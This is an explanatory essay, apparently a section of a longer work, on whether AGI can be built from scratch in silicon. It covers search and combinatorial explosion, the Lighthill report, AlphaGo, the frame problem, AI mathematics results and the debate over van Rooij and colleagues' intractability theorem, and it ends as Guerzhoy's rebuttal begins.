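# Can General Intelligence Be Built in Silicon Without Copying the Brain? The Combinatorial and Engineering Obstacles

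## What does it mean to build a general intelligence from scratch, and what is said to stand in the way?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The word "general" sets it apart from programs that do one thing, such as playing chess. Engineers have hoped to build such a system on computer chips since the 1950s, and sceptics have said for about as long that they will fail. Many of these sceptics accept that a machine could think in principle. They object that the job is too big, because there are too many possible designs to search, too many parts to fit together, or too little computing power. Some conclude that the only workable route is to copy the human brain, since it is known to work.

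Whether they are right depends partly on whether somebody has already done it. In 2026 well-informed people disagree about that too.

### Has anyone built one already?

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each, borrowing from the tests psychologists give people. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, scored 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

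OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*). A system could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still not meet this one, because they deliberately leave out the specialised know-how that jobs require. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of reasoning tests, gives a third definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a model can do a task superbly and still fall short if it needed far more practice than a person would.

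Discussions of AGI also confuse breadth with level of ability, which Musser distinguishes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google defines AGI by breadth, so he dates it to those early models. Others reserve the term for superhuman systems.

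*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, answers yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main argument that we credit other people with intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence, which rise from adequate conversation, to olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, to revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judge that current models have passed the first two tiers and point out that few humans reach the third.

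Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in the same journal. In a longer version, which Marcus published online in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing high test scores with flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, the original meaning of AGI. Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models tended to give a confident verdict. Their economic evidence is weaker because part of it consists of 2023 estimates of how many job tasks AI could handle, which predate the models in dispute.

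Company executives have also claimed that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February, so Huang is not a neutral judge. R&D World reported that he had already declared AGI achieved in the spring, by a much weaker definition: an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at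 zero.

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. The society found that the field has no generally accepted test and that nobody had tried Astra on many of the existing ones. The scores it could collect were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

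AGI exists under some definitions, but nobody has shown that it exists under others. More testing will not settle which definition to prefer. The choice matters less for assessing the alleged obstacles, though, because Astra and its rivals already do much of what people do with their minds, and any argument that AGI is out of reach has to be consistent with that.

### Four routes

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes three ways to get there.

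To build AI from scratch, which Eth calls "de novo AGI", engineers devise their own methods for computer chips without reproducing the structure of any particular brain. A second route is AI loosely inspired by the brain. Researchers study how the human brain is organised and copy certain key features, hoping that those are the important ones. In the third route, brain emulation, a team scans one particular person's brain, turns the scan into a model and runs the model on a computer. If the copy is close enough, it behaves as that person would.

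A fourth route is to build a machine that is only partly silicon. Researchers grow living nerve cells on a grid of electrodes and use the grid to send the cells signals and read their firing. The cells do the computing, so nobody needs to understand them well enough to simulate them.

Today's neural networks are best classed with the from-scratch route, where Eth also puts machine learning, although the border is blurry. A neural network is a large collection of simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights. The name and the basic unit come from simplified models of nerve cells from the 1940s, but the resemblance to the brain mostly stops there. Engineers chose the arrangement of units in a modern language model because it trains well on the chips they have, and did not copy it from a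 wiring diagram of the brain.

"From scratch" describes the structure of the machine, not the material it learns from. One could fairly object that a machine trained on an enormous body of human writing doesn't start from nothing, and this matters when people compare how efficiently machines and children learn. But the fact that a model learns its skills from books doesn't support the claim that engineers must copy the brain's wiring.

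### How possibilities multiply

Most of the alleged obstacles rest on one piece of arithmetic. Suppose a mind has thirty components, and an engineer has ten options for each. Each component multiplies the number of possible designs, and so the time needed to search them all, by ten. Thirty components therefore allow 10^30 designs. A machine that built and tested a billion designs every second would need 10^21 seconds to try them all, or roughly 3 × 10^13 years, which is more than two thousand times the age of the universe.

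This multiplication of possibilities is called combinatorial explosion. The example depends on a large, unstated assumption that the engineer learns nothing from a failed design and cannot judge any component separately. If each component could be tested separately, 300 tests (thirty times ten) would be enough.

The same arithmetic appears in the debate about what counts as intelligent. In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging machines by their answers, because a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. The usual response is that no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant because his objection is conceptual, but it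 matters a great deal to an engineer. A machine that copes with arbitrary questions cannot have stored all its answers in advance, so it must have some much shorter way of producing them, and sceptics worry that finding it may itself require a search too large to carry out.

Computer scientists describe such searches by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if adding 1 to n multiplies the steps by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. The two can look alike when n is small. The times below assume a billion steps a second.

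| Size n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 4 × 10^13 years |

Faster computers help much more with some problems than with others. If the time needed to solve a problem of size n grows as n³, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem ten times as large, but if it grows as 2ⁿ, the same computer can only increase n by about ten, for example from 50 to 60. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but only with resources that grow faster than any polynomial in n.

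Usually nobody knows for certain whether a problem is intractable or whether a fast method just hasn't been found yet, but theorists can often show that it is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Many practical problems are quick to check but apparently slow to solve. For example, suppose you have a list of 100 large numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to exactly a given target. Checking a proposed answer only requires adding up the chosen numbers, but finding one could mean going through 2^100 possible selections. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for all the quickly checkable ones, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

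NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a problem. Other instances can be easy. If all 100 numbers are even and the target is odd, for example, the answer is obviously no. The instances met in practice may also be much easier than the worst ones. Anyone who argues from NP-hardness that AI will fail must therefore also show that an intelligent machine would face the hard instances.

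A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, while FLOPS is the number of such operations per second. A chip running at 10^15 FLOPS would take a little over 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A hundred thousand of these chips would take about 28 hours if they shared the work perfectly, which real clusters do not. People who estimate computing needs consider the total and the rate separately because the time required depends on both.

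### Where the obstacles are supposed to lie

Sceptics locate the trouble in five places.

1. **Solving problems.** A thinking machine has to plan, and every choice opens up further choices. Twenty steps with ten options at each make 10^20 possible plans.
2. **Learning.** A machine that learns must settle on one way of behaving out of all those that fit its experience. Some theorists argue that learning to behave like a human is intractable, whatever the method.
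3. **Finding a design.** Somebody has to come up with a machine capable of learning in the first place. Evolution did it for brains, but with billions of years and an enormous number of animals to try things out on.
4. **Joining the parts.** Vision, memory, language and planning may each work alone and fail together. Thirty parts make 435 pairs, any of which might clash, before one even considers trouble among three or more at once.
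5. **Hardware.** Chips may be unable to supply the operations, the memory or the electrical power.

Claims about the obstacles to building AGI from scratch vary widely in strength. The strongest is that it is impossible, no matter how much time or money is spent. A weaker claim is that it is possible but intractable, because the resources it needs grow so steeply that larger budgets barely help. The weakest is that it is possible but expensive. The cost may still be more than anyone will pay, but it is finite, and cheaper chips or better methods would reduce it.

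These claims are easy to confuse. Intractability is about how the work grows with the size of the problem, but a human mind is one fixed size. One exponential search in the table above finishes in 13 days. To show that AGI is out of reach, one has to show that the work grows exponentially and that reaching human-level ability would take more computation than is practical.

A single working machine would refute the first claim and show that at least one route was feasible, whatever the worst case looks like. It would not refute the third, because the machine could still be ruinously expensive. The brain already shows that physics permits general intelligence on about 20 watts, the figure ARC Prize uses when it compares the energy use of people and models. But it doesn't show whether engineers can find an arrangement of silicon that does the same job, or how long they would have to look.

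## Does solving problems require searching too many possibilities?

The worry about search goes back to the first attempts to make computers solve problems. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, which they hoped would work on any problem a user could state precisely. The user described the starting situation, the goal and the permitted steps. The program compared the situation with the goal and picked a step that would reduce the difference. If something blocked that step, the program made removing the obstacle its next goal. This method could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the puzzle has only 27 possible arrangements.

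The possible courses of action in a problem form a tree that branches at every step. With b choices per step, there are b paths after one step, b × b after two and b^d after d steps. Working backwards from the goal helps, but a program still has to back up and try another branch whenever it picks a bad step. The General Problem Solver failed on anything resembling a real-world problem because there were too many branches to search, and faster hardware helped little because the number of paths grew exponentially.

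### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research. He was an expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, and he spent two months on the review. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

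Lighthill singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of twenty-five years of disappointment. Programs that proved theorems by mechanically applying the rules of logic had raised high hopes in the 1950s, but the explosion quickly cancelled out the gains from faster computers. Speech recognition that improved with examples looked feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Lighthill greatly admired Terry Winograd's program, which held typed conversations about blocks on a table top, but it needed a large computer and still responded slowly. He expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

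Lighthill argued that the programs that worked well did so because people had filled them with knowledge of one particular subject. The best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player, and they scored positions with a formula built from human experience of the game. He wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human". On his account, a program could either be general and face too many possibilities to search, or avoid that problem by borrowing human intelligence, one subject at a time. This is a better argument than counting the possibilities alone, because it explains the successes as well as the failures.

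The best-known reply came from John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of the field. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he pointed out that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually points a search in a sensible direction but guarantees nothing. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

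Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, thought it did not matter that people supplied the heuristics, because one of the field's goals was to learn how to write knowledge down in a form that shortens a search. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with large bodies of knowledge "almost an act of faith". But he conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. Lighthill's dilemma depended on this problem, which remained unsolved for a long time.

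Lighthill won the argument in Britain. Funding for basic AI research there dried up quickly, according to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025). Howe, who ran Edinburgh's AI department for nearly twenty years, describes a decade-long loss of confidence that reached the United States in a milder form in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007). He dates the recovery to 1983, when the British government launched a large programme in information technology. But Lighthill's influence is not good evidence that he was right about search. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) finds that the council steered the supposedly independent review at the outset, and traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

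Lighthill also claimed less than people sometimes remember. He reported a general view, which proved roughly right, that systems able to learn over a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the 20th century, and he refused to speculate beyond that.

### Cutting down the tree

Programmers already had one remedy that requires no knowledge of the subject: alpha-beta pruning, which works for two-player games such as chess. Suppose a program has found that move A leads to an even position at worst. It then turns to move B and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins a queen. It can drop B without looking at the other replies, because B is already worse than A. Throughout the tree, the program keeps track of the best result that each side can already force and abandons any branch that one side would never allow. Its final choice is as good as if it had examined everything to the same depth.

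The saving is greatest when the program always tries the strongest move first. One good reply is then enough to rule out each bad move, so the program must consider all b options only at every second level of the tree. It then examines about b^(d/2) positions at the end of the search, roughly the square root of the original b^d. A well-written program can get close to this, according to *Alpha Beta*, a guide for chess programmers.

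A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn on average. The table below counts the moves of both sides and uses the exact minimum for alpha-beta (2b^(d/2) − 1 when d is even). It assumes a computer examines a billion positions a second.

| Moves ahead | Full search | Alpha-beta at best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million positions (1.5 milliseconds) | 2,449 positions (2.4 microseconds) |
| 8 | 2.3 × 10^12 (38 minutes) | 3 million (3 milliseconds) |
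| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 (107 years) | 3.7 billion (4 seconds) |
| 80, roughly a whole game | 3 × 10^123 (10^107 years) | 10^62 (4 × 10^45 years) |

Alpha-beta pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same work, as if chess had six legal moves per turn instead of 35. The number of positions to search still grows exponentially, so pruning helps enormously with looking 12 moves ahead but does not make it feasible to look 80 ahead.

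The gain also depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If the order is random, the work grows roughly as b^(3d/4), and the 12-move search takes about 22 hours instead of four seconds. A program therefore needs some idea of which moves are good before it searches them, though ordering them perfectly would require already knowing the answer.

McCarthy had noticed something similar in the chess programs of his day, which usually erred because they had never examined the right line of play, and less often because they had misjudged the position at the end of one. He lost a £250 bet that depended on programs rising above amateur level by 1978. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that people had largely written by hand, so it did not help resolve Lighthill's dilemma.

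### Judgement that a machine learns for itself

The board game Go was much harder. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are about 10^360 possible games. Alpha-beta would at best reduce this to about 10^180. Nobody had managed to write a good formula for scoring Go positions either, because strong players rely on a feel for the board that they cannot fully put into words.

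AlphaGo, from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, learned such a feel from examples. One of its two neural networks gave each legal move in a position a probability, so that the search could concentrate on the promising moves. DeepMind trained this network on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The second network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game.

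The first network reduces b, the number of moves considered at each position, and the second reduces d, the number of moves searched ahead. Suppose only five moves per position are worth considering and looking ten moves ahead is enough. The search then covers 5^10 lines, or about ten million, instead of 10^360. The real program had no fixed cut-offs and divided its search according to the networks' estimates, but it reduced the search in the same way.

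AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. In an earlier match, against the European champion, it had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. A 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself and became stronger still. Sutherland had said nobody knew how to do this. People still designed the network and wrote down the rules of Go, but the heuristics came from self-play.

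Go makes learning from practice unusually easy. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner, so a program can generate as many practice games as it needs and always find out whether it won. A sceptic could accept AlphaGo's results and still doubt that the method works outside games.

### The frame problem

A move in Go adds one stone, perhaps removes a few others, and leaves the rest of the board unchanged. Actions in the world are harder to describe. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969 when they tried to express actions in formal logic. A robot given only the rule that painting a box makes it red cannot deduce that the box is still in the same room afterwards. Somebody has to add that painting doesn't move the box, change its weight or open the door. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts that might change, there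 could be 100,000 such statements, nearly all recording that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

This is the frame problem in its original, narrow form, and logicians eventually found workable solutions. In most of them, the program treats a fact as still true unless there is evidence that it has changed.

Philosophers worried about the broader problem of how a thinker works out which of its beliefs matter to the question at hand. Jerry Fodor turned this into an argument against computers as general reasoners, first in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and later in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He observed that any belief might turn out to bear on any other. A fact about pollen, for example, can settle a murder case. Some judgements depend on everything a person believes, such as whether a new theory is simpler than its rivals or fits better with the rest of what they know. But on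 Fodor's understanding of computation, each step responds only to the piece of data it is working on. To make such a judgement, a computer would have to go through all its beliefs, which would take too long. If it went through only some of them, it would first have to pick out the relevant ones, which requires the ability to judge relevance that it still lacks.

A computer could easily go through a million beliefs one at a time, but there are far more possibilities to search when combinations matter. A million beliefs form about 5 × 10^11 pairs and 8 × 10^27 sets of five.

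People don't solve the general problem either. Detectives sometimes miss the decisive clue. Map-makers noticed in the 16th century that the coasts of Africa and South America seem to fit together, but most geologists did not accept that the continents move until the 1960s. People can't be searching exhaustively, because someone who had one thought every second for forty years, without sleeping, would have about 1.3 billion thoughts, too few to consider each of those pairs of beliefs once. Newell and Simon's definition of general intelligence, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), accordingly requires only behaviour that suits the situation "within some limits of speed and complexity".

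If judging relevance perfectly is intractable, then brains don't do it, and a machine doesn't need to do it to match them. Fodor's argument would be a barrier for silicon alone only if brains could do something that no computer can do efficiently, and he never showed that they can. He was still right that people pick out what matters far better than chance, and that nobody in 1983 could explain how.

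Language models are at least one example of a machine doing something similar with a manageable amount of computation. A model's knowledge is spread across the network's weights rather than stored as a list of beliefs to search, and a large share of the weights help produce every word. In the standard design, the model also compares each word of the text with every earlier word to determine which ones matter. For a text of 100,000 words, that makes about five billion pairs at each layer of the network. This is a lot of computation, but it grows with the square of the text's length, so it is polynomial. Models still overlook things that matter, as people do.

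The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 test a limited version of this skill, since players get no instructions and must find out what matters. According to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, Astra solved 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them, and used 51.7% fewer actions than people on average. Those figures come from the higher-scoring of its two set-ups, in which the software preserved the model's reasoning between calls. Blind trial and error would have used far more actions than people did. But each game is a small, closed world, so these results are only weak evidence about Fodor's open-ended kind of relevance.

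### The test of mathematics

Lighthill used theorem proving as one of his main examples, and it is still a good test of the objection. If a formal proof has 1,000 steps and there are 100 options at each step, there are 10^2000 candidate proofs. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-hard, so almost certainly no method does it quickly in every case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that, without a limit on length, no program can always tell whether a proof exists.

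Machines have nevertheless become very good at proving theorems. In 2024 DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by combining a language model with parts of classic search algorithms. A year later an OpenAI language model reached gold-medal standard by writing its proofs in ordinary language, without any tools, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The model worked for hours and presumably tried many ideas that failed, but nobody had programmed it with a tree of logical steps to search.

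Progress on research-level problems was even faster. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath was about 5% when the problems came out in July 2025, and Astra later scored 97.6%. By late September 2026, Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

The people who set those problems already knew the answers. Open problems make a better test because no solution can have been in the training data. Before Astra's release, OpenAI used an internal version of it to solve ten open problems, in areas including group theory, sphere packing and quantum games. The model then wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions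 took about $2,000 worth of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

That price puts a rough limit on how much searching the model did. Even at a dollar per million tokens, $2,000 buys only two billion tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is enough to write out every possible two-word phrase, but far too few for every three-word phrase. Trying every possibility could never have produced a proof several pages long, so the model must have chosen its steps very well. However, the $2,000 doesn't include the cost of training or of failed attempts on other problems. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success.

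AI solved harder problems later in the year. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, found by an internal model. The conjecture held that any four-dimensional space that can be continuously stretched and bent into an ordinary sphere can also be turned into one using only smooth changes. The model constructed infinitely many exceptions. ITHome's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* puts the six papers at about 465 pages. A Lean proof establishes the central result, that the conjecture is false, by a different route from the papers. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) ranks the result with AI's solutions of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, both from the same year.

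Lighthill might have answered that much of the intelligence was still human. One of the papers uses a calculation that the topologist Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s to tell the new spaces apart, and Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford said that the proof drew partly on his work, though he also found new ideas in it. But human mathematicians inherit their tools too. Lighthill's complaint was that somebody had to put the right knowledge into each program by hand, for each subject. That complaint no longer applies to a general model that has learned from a vast library and picks out the relevant parts for itself.

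None of this makes the worst case easier, since solving more instances cannot refute a claim of NP-hardness. Even a model that could settle the Riemann hypothesis would still have to try up to 10^77 possibilities to guess a random 256-bit password, because a random string contains no pattern to exploit. By contrast, the questions mathematicians care about come out of existing theory and resemble questions that people have answered before, and a half-finished proof often shows whether it is on the right track.

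NP-hardness is a barrier in practice only if the problems that matter are among the hard instances. For a large part of research mathematics they turned out not to be, even though the combinatorial explosion was expected to be worst there. Some important problems may still be out of reach. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a test that may help to find them. An AI system must prove or disprove each of 68 significant problems, all still open in August 2026, within a fixed budget. The budget keeps developers from compensating for poor judgement by paying for more search.

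In mathematics, as in Go, answers can be checked quickly and reliably. Lean can reject a bad proof in minutes, whereas the harm from a bad economic policy may take years to appear, and even then people will argue about the cause. Quick checking matters more for how a machine could acquire good judgement than for the size of the search. AlphaGo and Astra need so little search when they run because an enormous amount of computation went into training them. A sceptic can therefore argue that the combinatorial explosion has only moved from solving problems to learning how to solve them.

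## Is learning to behave like a human provably intractable?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present the most ambitious version of this worry in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They use a mathematical proof to argue that nobody can produce a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so they grant that a program that behaves like a human could exist. But they deny that anyone could find it by learning from examples of human behaviour, even with perfect data and any learning method people may ever invent.

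### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. The examples contain no errors and come from exactly the right distribution, D, which sets how likely each situation and behaviour is. Real engineers have worse data, mostly text from the internet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if learning to behave like a human is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

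The task is called AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia receives a size limit, K, and access to the examples. She must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

- **s** is a situation, written as a string of up to n zeros and ones. A larger n allows more complex situations.
- **B** is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is how many there are.
- **Bₛ** is the set of behaviours that humans might display in situation s.
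- **A(s)** is what the program does in situation s, so the left-hand side is how often it does something a human might do.
- **|Bₛ|/|B|** is the chance level, the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random.
- **ε(n)** is the required margin over chance. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

Likewise, the learning method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way.

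Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and humans might display any of eight in each situation. Picking at random then succeeds 0.78% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin over chance is 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed 0.79% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low because if even this is intractable, so is anything we would recognise as human-like. They also let her assume that the program runs quickly once she has it, so the only difficulty is finding it.

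### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to human thought. The data are strings of n zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. The task is to determine which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either an efficient program no longer than k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the advantage over a coin toss in the second case is at most about 10^−30.

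These situations can be hard to tell apart because labels can look random even when a short program generates them. If a perfect program of k bits exists, then any program of that length that fits about 70 examples per bit will almost certainly be right on at least 99% of new ones. The main difficulty is therefore finding a program that fits, rather than getting enough examples, since there are about 10^301 possible programs of just 1,000 bits. Van Rooij and colleagues use a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, who proved that learning programs in this sense is NP-hard.

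They then argue by contradiction. Suppose some learning method solved AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the two labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. The chance level is now 1/2.
2. Run the learning method on the data, and test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program, because the method is allowed to fail on most runs.
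4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, repeating the method will eventually produce a program that beats chance by the required margin, which can't happen if no program beats chance. The number of repetitions is manageable, because if each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. Testing a program on a million fresh examples measures its accuracy to within roughly 0.05 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to detect a one-point margin.

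A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can do this. If they are right, AI-by-Learning is intractable too. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that no existing AI system can have solved an intractable problem, because each was produced by a procedure that was practical to run. They call such systems "decoys", which seem human in casual use but very different under careful testing. They say these systems fail to meet even the theorem's low bar and are wrong in exponentially many situations.

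An excellent program can still be wrong in exponentially many situations. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 zeros and ones. A program that handled 99.9% of them correctly would get about 10^27 wrong, and at that accuracy the number of errors would grow exponentially with the length of the string. The claim that existing systems miss the low bar is much more damaging, if true.

Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could tractably imitate each ability and tractably join the results, they could tractably imitate the whole, which contradicts the theorem. So either some of the pieces or the joining must be intractable. They add that abilities such as language and reasoning can't be tractably imitated even on their own, because people can apply them to any subject. This reasoning is valid, but it depends entirely on the theorem, so it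 gives no separate reason to believe it.

### One distribution or all of them?

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the theorem does not establish what its authors say it does. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

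Guerzhoy's main objection concerns D, which is the distribution of human behaviour in van Rooij and colleagues' description of Dr. Ingenia's task. In the proof, however, the learning method receives data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on those data, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if the method has to succeed on every distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. With that requirement, the theorem means that no fast method can learn every efficient program from examples. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

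The proof does not depend on the data being about humans, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same steps would "prove" that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it in 2012. They would also rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial.

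The theorem is thus a worst-case result. Guerzhoy compares applying it to human behaviour to calling a specific logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of that general kind are NP-hard. Such a puzzle can be solved quickly if each of its conditions involves only two statements.

This also undermines the argument from ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has better data than any real engineer, but her task is far harder in another respect because her method must handle any possible data. We therefore can't infer with certainty from the difficulty of her task how hard theirs is.

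### Why a learner needs preferences

Much of human behaviour follows regular patterns. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. A learning method can exploit these patterns through its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others that lets it generalise from limited data.

Learning is impossible without a preference for some patterns over others. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to label them all with 0 or 1. After a learner has seen the labels of six strings, there are four ways to label the other two, and all four fit the data equally well. Averaged over all 256 labellings, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen labels right. The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this result to show that no learning method is better than any other if every possible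 pattern is equally likely.

But suppose that each of the six labels matches the first digit of its string. A learner that prefers simple rules will guess that the other two do as well. This guess is no better than any other if all labellings are equally likely, but it is a very good one if simple rules are common. The convolutional network that learned ImageNet in 2012 had a more specific bias, which was to look for the same features everywhere in a picture. That bias would suit arbitrary data poorly, but it suits photographs because a cat in the corner looks much like a cat in the middle.

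The Ingenia theorem goes beyond a no-free-lunch theorem. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a learner that preferred short programs would succeed with unlimited computation, and Hirahara's result is about how long the search takes. Guerzhoy accepts that inductive bias plays no direct part in the proof. Inductive bias is relevant, though, because it explains how a method can fail on most conceivable data and still work on the data people care about.

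A learning method could ignore its examples and print a program that its designer had written beforehand. If that program behaved like a human, the method would immediately solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour, though it would be useless for almost everything else. So for any fixed size of situation, some method can handle human behaviour quickly, provided that a suitable program exists. A theorem about all efficiently sampled distributions cannot settle the practical question of whether engineers can find such a method.

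### Can anyone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy thinks that someone might in principle prove a theorem about human behaviour itself, but he sees three barriers.

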